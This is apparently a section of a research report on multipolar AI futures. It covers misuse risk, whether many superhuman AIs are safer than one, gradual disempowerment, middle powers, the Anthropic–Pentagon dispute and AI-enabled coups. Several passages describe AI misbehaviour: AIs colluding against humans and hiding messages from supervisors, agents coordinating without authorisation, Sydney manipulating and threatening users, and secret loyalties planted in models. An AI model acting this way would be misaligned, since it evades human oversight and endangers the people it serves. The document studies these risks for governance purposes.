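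Some holders also pose much more risk than others. If 5 of the 500 each carry a yearly risk of 0.1% and the other 495 each carry a hundredth of that, the ten-year risk is about 10%. If 499 are harmless and one is a terrorist group with a 10% chance of success each year, the ten-year risk is 65%. So who the holders are matters more than how many there are. The first few holders of a powerful AI are likely to be large companies with security teams and a lot to lose, and later ones are more likely to include people with neither.

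The number of holders also differs from the number of developers, because it depends on how models are released. A company that sells access through its own servers may have a billion users, but it can filter their requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic held back general release of its new models in November until it had better classifiers, the programs that do this filtering. People who download an open-weight model run it without those filters, and its maker cannot recall it. One such release could bring about much of RAND's Wild Frontier scenario, in which small groups gain the power that states lose.

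More developers do increase the number of holders indirectly, because each is another place to steal a model from. If every developer had a 5% chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 23% with five developers and 40% with ten. Racing makes this worse if it leads companies to skimp on security. Amodei said one of the two purposes of the November delay was to protect model weights better.

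### Defence, scrutiny and backups

Supporters of wide access reply that it spreads protection as well as danger. Amodei himself expects AI to be among the best tools against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. In the strong-defence column, defences stop nine attacks in ten, so 500 holders are about as dangerous as 50 would be without those defences. For total risk not to rise, defences would have to improve by that much again with every tenfold increase in holders.

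That seems most plausible in cyber security, where one person can find a flaw and everyone can install the fix. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because a town with an excellent AI still cannot make a vaccine without a factory, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, the attackers can start at once, while the defenders still have patches to install. Altman has said that developers may have to slow down so that society has time to "harden" against each new level of capability.

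Another reply is that more people examining a system will find more of its faults. If each independent examiner has a 5% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 23% with five examiners and 92% with fifty. This is a good argument for letting many outsiders test a model, but a weaker one for publishing the weights, because some of the fifty will keep what they find to themselves and nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

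A world with several developers also has no single point of failure. If one company's system breaks down or turns out to be faulty, customers can switch to another, and the working systems can help contain the damage. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance each year of a failure that could cause a catastrophe. If no failure can be contained, the yearly risk of catastrophe is almost 10%, compared with 2% for a single developer. If the other four can contain any one failure, the risk falls far below 2%. The actual risk depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which may differ between computer viruses and biological ones.

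The backup argument favours having several different models, while misuse risk comes from many groups holding any dangerous model. Five hundred groups running copies of one open-weight model create the full misuse risk but provide no backup, because the copies share the same flaws.

### The price of restricting access

Keeping powerful AI in few hands reduces misuse but gives those few more power over everyone else. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists preventing concentrated power among the benefits of competition. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Altman thinks AI could go very badly in two ways, either because people lose control to AI or because power concentrates in one person or company.

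Going from 50 holders to 5 cuts the ten-year risk of catastrophic misuse by 34 percentage points, from 39% to 5%. But it might also raise the chance that one of the remaining holders seizes lasting control over everyone else. If a seizure would be as bad as a misuse catastrophe, the restriction is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 34 points to the chance of one. If a seizure would be ten times as bad, the limit is 3.4 points. People can recover from many catastrophes, but they might never remove a ruler whose AI does all the work of soldiers and police. Someone who expects most misuse to be survivable therefore has good reason to accept a high risk of it to make a seizure less likely.

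Companies that ask for restrictions may also have commercial motives. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious, saying that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while the argument over AI is public. The accusation can be fair even if the danger is real, because a licensing rule that kept AI away from terrorists could also keep it from a university or a small country.

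Selling access through monitored servers is a compromise, since it lets many people use a powerful AI while only a few have a copy of it. It protects against misuse only as well as the filters work, and every user depends on a company that can raise its prices or cut them off.

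## Would people be safer with many superhuman AI systems than with one?

People would probably be safer with many superhuman AI systems if each had only a small chance of sharing human values, if the systems did not all fail together, and if the friendly ones had enough power to protect people. People would be less safe if one hostile system could do irreparable harm, or if hostile systems joined forces. Even with many obedient systems, people might have little influence, because competing firms and governments have reasons to replace them with machines.

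### One system in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who use their Lag-Attack-Defence model to study whether one AGI would disable the rest, tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many AGIs than with one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of being safe. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

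Even if most AGIs did not care about people, people might gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states often do. Rivalry among the AIs could also restrain hostile ones. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that the success of an AI's bid for power depends on the opposition it meets as well as on its own ability, and other AIs would be part of that opposition. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, suggests that one AI might stop a rival from wiping out humanity if the rival would benefit more from the extinction. That would protect people only while their deaths would upset the balance among the AIs.

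The thought experiment doesn't specify how many aligned AI systems people need. In a large population the aligned share is close to 10%, which helps people only if 10% is enough. The table gives the chance of reaching two thresholds.

| Number of AGIs | Chance that at least one in twenty is aligned | Chance that at least one in four is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 20 | 88% | 4% |
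| 100 | 98% | almost 0% |

A large population of AGIs is far safer than a single winner if a few friendly ones can protect people. But if a quarter of the AGIs must be on people's side, a single winner gives people better odds, because a large population will almost certainly fall short of that share.

The share of resources held by aligned AGIs might also shrink. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention an "alignment tax", the possibility that the extra constraints on aligned systems make them slightly less capable. If aligned AGIs started with 10% of all resources, and their resources grew by 18% a year while the others' grew by 20%, they would hold less than 5% after 50 years.

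Better alignment methods would weaken the case for many systems. If each AGI independently had a 90% chance of being aligned, a single AGI would be safe 90% of the time, while a population of 20 would include at least one hostile member about 88% of the time. The other 19 might easily contain it. But if one hostile AGI could release a pathogen that nobody could stop, the population of 20 would be much more dangerous. The case for many systems is therefore strongest when alignment usually fails and defence is easier than attack.

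### Shared origins

The 10% calculation treats each AGI as an independent draw. A hundred AGIs from five developers might be closer to five draws, because copies of one model have the same values. The chance that at least one developer had succeeded at alignment would then be 41%. If every developer used the same alignment method, and it worked either for all of them or for none, the chance would be 10% no matter how many AGIs there were.

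Models from different companies can pick up the same fault from public data. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. It called itself Sydney, was emotionally volatile and sometimes manipulated or threatened users. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make Meta's Llama 3.1 405B behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and a model that can imitate Sydney when prompted may not have Sydney's faults otherwise. Still, two AGIs from rival companies may be less independent than they seem.

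Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a single alignment method is less likely to work on a more varied population of AI systems. They also think that more AGI projects would make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AGI, or to find and disable a dangerous one. They are therefore unsure whether adding projects would make people safer overall, even though it would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

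Testing each AI system separately would not show whether many systems are safe together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that developers test systems for dangerous capabilities in isolation, and recommends including other agents in the tests. It also raises the possibility, which it calls speculative, that harmful goals or abilities could emerge from large numbers of simple AI systems. If so, Drexler's proposal to replace one general AI with many limited services would be less safe than it seems.

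### Rivalry and collusion

Rivalry might help people even if no AI cared about them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that chooses whether to trade with people or steal from them. If it steals too much, people flee and its future income falls, so it takes only part of what they make. People can also threaten to produce no more than they need to live on, which makes stealing unprofitable. People are worse off under assumptions that weaken their position, but catastrophe is not inevitable.

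Having several AIs would give people more places to flee to, so each AI would have a reason to take less from them. Suppose 1% of the people under an AI leave for every percentage point of their output that it takes. The AI gets the most by taking 50%. If a rival AI next door makes leaving easier, so that 2% leave for every percentage point, the AI gets the most by taking 25%. This protection requires the AIs to want something people make, and it disappears if the AIs agree to send back people who flee.

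*Gaming the Future* expresses the hope that a variety of AIs will check and balance one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, worries that AGIs with different goals would cooperate so well that they would amount to a single AGI. They could treat one another fairly and still rule people like a government that nobody can restrain. Bayesian Investor's blog post *cooperation with and between agis* (2022) discusses this danger in response to *Gaming the Future*.

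Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that AIs hostile to one another might still cooperate against people. Ruthenis compares people to a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The tribe offers to help one nation against the other, but the nations' envoys meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, and understand each other much better. The first nation uses the tribe's offer to win concessions from the second, and the two divide the territory between them. Ruthenis thinks AIs could do the same simply because they could negotiate with one another much faster than with people.

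AIs might have other advantages as negotiators. They could hide messages to one another in text that looks ordinary to human supervisors. They might reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do without asking. They might read one another's code and jointly build a successor that served all their goals in agreed proportions. People could not safely join such a deal, because they could not check what the successor would do. Ruthenis finds these possibilities plausible but does not think an alliance against people would require them.

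It would be hard for people to buy protection from one AI against another. Suppose people hold resources worth 20, and two AIs could work together to seize everything and get 10 each. People could offer one AI 12 to defend them, but it would gain from accepting only if the defence cost it less than 2. It would also have to refrain from taking the remaining 8 afterwards, and people would have no way to make it keep its promise.

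One commenter on Ruthenis's post replies that it leaves out partly aligned AIs. These could easily form a coalition because they would share a concern for human welfare, while misaligned AIs would have nothing in common and could only form an alliance of necessity. The commenter compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and thinks Germany and Japan would have turned on each other if they had won. An aligned AI could also negotiate on people's behalf as quickly as the other AIs. Ruthenis's argument is therefore most convincing when no AI is on humanity's side. If five AGIs each had an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there would be a 59% chance that none of them was.

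Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AGIs to have trouble making deals. They rely on Fearon's explanation of why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off, which is that each side has reasons to lie about its strength and neither can be sure the other will keep its word. They think both problems would apply to AGIs unless designers gave them a drive to tell the truth and honour agreements. AGIs that can't trust one another would find it hard to maintain an alliance against people, but would be more likely to fight wars among themselves. Trust would make those wars less common but increase the danger of collusion. AGIs might also combine just long enough to defeat humanity and then fight over what they had taken.

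METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that many copies of one company's agents had coordinated without authorisation. Because the agents all came from the same company, the finding is better evidence about copies of one model than about rival systems with different goals.

### Wars among AI systems

A war between AIs could kill people even if the AIs weren't hostile to them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that long and indecisive fighting among AGIs might make humanity a "civilian casualty", even if many of the AGIs were aligned. They think many AGIs are safer than one only if lasting conflict is unlikely enough.

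The further ahead one looks, the less likely a war that destroys humanity has to be each year for many AGIs to be safer than one. This is because people face the risk of a misaligned single winner only once, while the risk of war among many AGIs recurs every year. If a single winner has a 10% chance of being aligned and a world of many AGIs has a 1% chance each year of such a war, people are more likely to be alive in the world of many for the first 229 years, after which the single winner is safer. If the single winner's chance of being aligned were 50%, it would become the safer choice after 69 years. If the yearly risk of war kept shrinking, the total risk might never get that high, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model gives no reason to expect it to shrink.

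People might also be the first target. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* suggests that one of two misaligned AGIs might move against humans early to gain resources or control before the other did. Two aligned AGIs might also fight if their goals differed slightly, or if both needed something that only one could have. For example, if two neighbouring countries disputed a river and each had an AGI that faithfully served its people, each AGI would be a threat to the other country's people.

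*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls for more work on AI systems that can reach deals that benefit everyone they represent, though it says this would help less if those people were bitterly opposed to one another. Better negotiators could stop two governments from stumbling into a war that neither wanted, but they could do little to stop a government determined to conquer its neighbour.

Some people think building one well-aligned system would be simpler, because many interacting systems have more points of failure and are harder to oversee. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) acknowledges that spreading ability among many agents guarantees nothing, but argues that a single system would still have to deal with people, institutions and other software once in use, so its designers would do better to prepare it for them from the start. It also predicts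 that users will abandon uncooperative systems, regulators will reject them and more cooperative competitors will replace them. That is plausible for a customer-service program, but a superintelligence that had defeated its rivals would have no competitors, and regulators might be unable to stop it.

### Firms that nobody steers

The dangers discussed so far come from AIs that want the wrong things. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how people could lose control without any AI or person planning it. In his story of a "Production Web", technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and the software soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that use it less fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another in building materials, construction,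 energy and manufacturing, and within a few years most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

The companies sell goods at very low prices, so nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer follow the money. Their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only keeping it content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies' factories and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

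Critch tells the story several ways to show that the details hardly matter. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Governments that want to shut the companies down would have to fight a civil war to do it.

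Critch calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it recovers from interference, and agent-agnostic because different participants can carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to stay away. Similarly, shutting down one company or aligning its AI would not stop the Production Web, because competitors would take its place. Developers who cut back on safety to keep up with rivals are in a similar process. Critch wants both AIs that care about human survival and less competitive pressure to produce.

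Critics object that the AIs in the story must be misaligned, because an AI that really served its shareholders would warn them, explain what the other companies were doing, and spend money on securing water and air. Defenders answer that each board would tell its AI to stop consulting it because consultation was slowing the company down, so the AI would be obeying its owners. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but any company that did so alone would fall behind.

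The disagreement is partly about how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose automated companies reinvest everything and grow by 20% a year. A company that spends 1% of its reinvestment money on people instead grows by 19.8%, and after 50 years it is still 92% as large as its competitors. A company whose growth fell to 10% because it waited for human decisions would be about a seventy-seventh of their size after the same period. Companies that provide for people could therefore survive competition much more easily than companies run by people.

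### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry from companies to all of society. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human participation. People can vote, strike or boycott, and even a ruler who ignores all of that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work, these institutions will no longer need people, and nobody has experience of a society like that.

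In the United States, wages and other pay for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies therefore depend on people as workers and customers. If AI made the economy ten times larger while labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, workers as a group would earn the same as now, but companies would have much less reason to care what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Rising prosperity could hide it, and in one simple model wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities.

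Governments might change in a similar way. States funded by oil revenue rather than taxes tend to depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. It would also have AI police and soldiers that would never refuse to fire on a crowd. In culture, harmful ideologies have so far been limited because a movement that destroys its followers dies with them, but an ideology that AIs could spread by themselves would not need living followers.

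Kulveit and colleagues think companies can influence the governments that might restrain them and the voters who might restrain those governments. A company that replaces its workers with AI earns more, spends some of the money on lobbying and advertising, and gets rules and public attitudes that let it replace more. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government no longer depends on them.

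Gradual disempowerment challenges the one-in-ten thought experiment because it could happen even if all ten systems did what their owners asked. The idea is also hard to disprove, because each step looks like ordinary progress. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking it through measures such as AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, interpret it, organise and fight back, as they have with other technologies. Their beliefs may matter more than the facts, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He thinks the greatest upheavals may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of superhuman AI as well as from the AI itself,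 so the future may bring abrupt reversals and open conflict instead of a smooth decline.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They expect companies and governments to gain influence over public opinion while people are trying to organise, and AI surveillance to break up protests before they become dangerous. Who is right depends largely on timing. A general strike would be effective today because it would stop the economy, but it would achieve little once machines did nearly all the work. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the damage is still hard to see. Jedlička's correction gives good reason to doubt that people would lose their influence without resisting, but less reason to expect them to do well in the conflict.

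Gradual disempowerment is harder to stop in a multipolar world, because a government that keeps people in its offices and army may fall behind one that replaces them with AI. A single world authority would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could reserve as much work for people as it liked. But if it replaced them instead, they would have nowhere else to go.

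## What power can smaller states, firms and communities hold?

Smaller states, firms and communities can all refuse what a great power wants, but most cannot hold out for long if it insists. A few smaller states control equipment or chips that every leading AI project needs. A leading AI company can refuse to serve its own government, which can then punish it and buy from a competitor. Communities have real control over data they have not published and models they already run, and some control over their land, but little say over how companies train the next model.

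### Countries without frontier AI

Almost no country outside the United States and China has a company that builds frontier AI. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht warns that countries without one could permanently lose their influence over world affairs. They would keep getting richer, but much more slowly than the leading countries. His argument assumes that AI keeps improving quickly, that American developers keep most of the profits, and that whoever uses the best AI gains power over everyone else. Under those conditions, he thinks Americans who lose their jobs to AI will be better placed than most foreigners, because they can vote for a government that taxes the developers.

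Access to the best models already depends on the American government. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners, which at first included no firm or government outside the United States, and the American government intervened when Anthropic wanted to add more. The government later used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off access to another model, Claude Fable 5, around the world. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model.

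A two-month delay would matter little for economic growth alone, even at 18% a year. Leicht's argument is more convincing for direct contests, such as cyber attacks and financial trading, where a country's AI has to beat an opponent's. A ministry's cyber defences could be excellent by last year's standards and still fail against an attacker using this month's AI.

Many governments want to build their own AI industry. Leicht thinks this would leave them further behind, because they lack capital and concentrated talent, and American developers already use their best models to build better ones. A government that protected a weak domestic AI company from competition would push its other firms into using worse AI, and those firms would soon need protection too. South Korea and Taiwan once protected their industries and then returned to world markets, but their economies were growing faster than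 the rest of the world at the time, unlike Europe's today.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank), Segal describes a more hopeful view among middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states. They hope that using AI widely will matter at least as much as inventing it, and that an advantage in one part of the supply chain will make them less dependent on Washington and Beijing. The four-month lag of open-weight models supports this hope, since any country can download those models. Leicht expects open-weight models to become a less reliable option, because followers are falling behind in compute and Chinese firms seem to be giving up on open release. Segal doubts that middle powers could ever catch up if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

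Several allies could build a frontier model together for perhaps $500 billion over four years. Rich democracies could afford that, but they would need American chips, which the US government could withhold.

Leicht would rather see countries offer land, electricity and political support for American-owned data centres in return for guaranteed use of the AI they run. He thinks the United States would find such a deal hard to break, because it would lose compute that it had already paid for. But if a country hosted 2% of a developer's compute and the deal collapsed, the developer would lose 2% of its capacity, while the country might lose all its access. Ten such countries acting together would be in a much stronger position, because they could threaten a fifth of the developer's capacity.

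Other countries have military bases or important exports to bargain with. The European Union has its market of about 450 million people, and companies that want to sell there accept its rules. This bargaining power is strongest when suppliers have capacity to spare. If AI is scarce and developers serve American customers first, as Leicht fears, they would lose less by leaving Europe.

### The Netherlands and Taiwan

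The Netherlands controls the export of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government declined to renew an export licence in 2019 after American lobbying. In 2023 the government also began requiring export licences for some of ASML's older machines. These decisions cost ASML business in China, which provided nearly half of its machine sales in early 2024.

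The Dutch government has therefore shown that it can refuse China, but it did so largely because the United States wanted it to. Refusing the United States would be harder, because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego and the United States claims legal authority over many foreign products that contain American technology. When the United States extended its controls on chip-making equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls, which left the formal decision with the Dutch government as long as its policy stayed close to American policy.

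Taiwan could disrupt AI development sooner than the Netherlands could. TSMC's chips can go into data centres within weeks or months, while a Dutch chip-making machine delivered today may not contribute to finished chips for a year or more. If a developer's compute normally tripled every year, six months without new chips would leave it with 58% of the compute it had expected. A six-month Dutch embargo would do much less immediate damage, so it would be a weak threat during a fast intelligence explosion.

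Washington has pressed Taiwan to move some of this production. In 2025 the American commerce secretary proposed that the United States make half the chips it needs, and Taiwan's chief negotiator rejected the idea. In a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Washington lowered its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. Taiwan's position in chipmaking thus helped it win lower tariffs, but each advanced factory in Arizona makes a future Taiwanese embargo less damaging.

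China could override Taiwan's decisions by force. Taiwan imports more than nine tenths of its energy, and its stocks of natural gas would last less than two weeks in a blockade. An invader might find little of use in Taiwan's chip factories, since Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. Taiwan's ability to deny everyone the chips may deter an attack, but it would not let Taiwan impose terms on China. The Netherlands and Taiwan can both make it more damaging to ignore them, which gives them more influence than their size suggests but does not make either one a pole.

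### Can a company be a pole?

A company would count as a pole only if it could withstand its own government as well as foreign ones. Segal regards the leading AI developers as powerful geopolitical actors in their own right. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in fiscal 2025, and the developers understand their technology better than regulators do. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command of China's AI companies. He considers it an open question whether the US government has similar control over American ones, citing the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

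American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, and the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the undisputed facts of what followed. On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk" or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

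Hegseth held that the president and his appointees decide how the armed forces fight, and he accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

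Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions but argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. For example, the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

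On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the law allowed Hegseth to restrict only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was about that narrow. He offered to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost until it had a replacement.

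OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In a leaked memo, whose tone he later apologised for, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". Whatever those safeguards are worth, a company has little control over a use of AI that its competitors will permit. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of refusing a particular use, all five would refuse only about a third of the time. Punishing the first company to refuse probably makes the others less willing to refuse.

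### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government under two laws in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she made her earlier temporary block on the measures permanent.

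On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in that case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted, whatever the supplier's motive. On this reading the government could also exclude an ordinary software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The dissenting judge thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct.

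ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges in the majority said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and the contract allowed. A government has the same interest in knowing that the weapons it buys will work when it needs them.

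In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance because the two courts disagreed. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing. Seventeen former national security officials support Anthropic and, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, warned that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fell out of favour and would discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

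### Could the government simply take the company?

The usual argument against treating companies as poles is that a government can always send the police to seize them. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. In a real emergency, a government might act without waiting for a court.

Seizing a company does not always give a government what it wants. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give it back within two months. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

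An AI company may be even harder to use after a seizure. Officials could copy the weights in hours, but the researchers who know how to improve the model could resign. If nobody improved it, open-weight models would match it in about four months at the present lag. This protection would fade once AI systems did most AI research, because the weights would then contain much of the expertise the government needed. A company that expects to become a pole by automating its own research would therefore make itself easier to seize.

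The government's behaviour in 2026 suggests that it depended on Anthropic to some extent. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. The ban also did not ruin the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but the appeals court noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion.

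Anthropic did not consent to the two uses, but it could not stop the Pentagon from excluding it and turning to a competitor. That is more independence than most companies have, but it does not make Anthropic a pole, because the government held back its strongest powers and never tried to force the company to hand over its models.

The same company has much more power over a weaker state. Segal warns that technology companies could cut such states off from models, data or compute in a dispute over taxes or content rules. That power depends partly on how the customer runs the AI. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down the copies of Claude it had delivered for the Pentagon's use. A small country that uses Claude through Anthropic's own servers has no such protection, and it would also lose access if Washington ordered the company to cut it off.

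### Shared between countries, seized within one

Power could stay divided among several countries even if a small group took over one or more of them. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI would make such takeovers easier, because it could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help.

They describe three ways this could happen:

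- A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to that person instead of to the law.
- Someone who helps to build an AI could give it a secret loyalty, which would spread as the government and army adopted it. Later systems could inherit the loyalty if the AI helped to build them.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

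The first danger comes mainly from governments, while the second and third could also come from a company's executives. Anthropic's refusals are relevant to the first because mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons would both reduce a ruler's need for willing helpers. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to include rules against helping with coups in their contracts with governments. A government could reject such rules, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's, and then exclude the company that insisted on them.

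The Pentagon's worry about hidden faults fits the second danger. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models were too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had hidden anything, but a loyalty instilled during training would work without any later access to the model. The paper therefore recommends that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

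If each of three poles had an independent 1% chance of a successful coup each year, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be about 45%, compared with 18% for a single pole. With three poles, though, a coup in one would leave two other governments free to resist it.

Rivalry also gives leaders reasons to keep AI projects secret and put a few people in charge of them, which makes a coup easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises against a single centralised national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Such a project could strengthen a country's position relative to other powers while weakening its citizens' protection against their own leaders.

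### Polycentric governance

Communities are self-governing groups within or across states, such as towns, professions and language groups. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how such groups manage things they share. She used the word "polycentric" for systems in which many centres make decisions independently but take one another into account, with none in charge of everything.

Elinor Ostrom's research on American police in the 1970s found that small and medium-sized forces generally patrolled neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but large organisations were better at running crime laboratories. AI may be similar. A school or clinic probably knows best how to use AI for its own work, while only a large organisation can pay for a frontier training run.

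In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared communities that had kept pastures, forests and irrigation systems in good condition for centuries with others that had ruined theirs. Villagers in Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, have had a rule since 1517 that nobody may send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed over the winter. Ostrom found eight design principles that most of the lasting arrangements shared. The table applies them to an invented example, a language group that owns a collection of speech recordings for training AI.

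| Ostrom's principle | In the language group |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows whose recordings are included and who may use them |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Recordings of ceremonies stay private, but lessons for children are open |
| Users help to make the rules | Speakers vote on new uses |
| Monitoring | People whom the speakers choose check what licence holders build |
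| Graduated penalties | A first breach brings a warning, and a serious one ends the licence |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A local panel hears complaints |
| Outside authorities respect the right to organise | Courts uphold the group's licence |
| Nested layers | The group joins others to negotiate with cloud companies |

In 2010, Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found good support for these principles. The studies concern natural resources, though, and AI is harder to control for two reasons. A village can see an extra cow on its pasture but not a copy of its data on a server abroad. The damage from a misused AI may also fall on people far outside the community that allowed it.

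A community depends on outside authorities to respect its right to organise. Subsidiarity, a principle in the European Union's treaties, puts decisions at the lowest level that can make them effectively. Under it, a town could decide how AI is used in its local school, while a national or international body would decide about models that might help to make a biological weapon. But someone has to judge which level is competent, and a central government that always makes that judgement itself can take back any power it has delegated.

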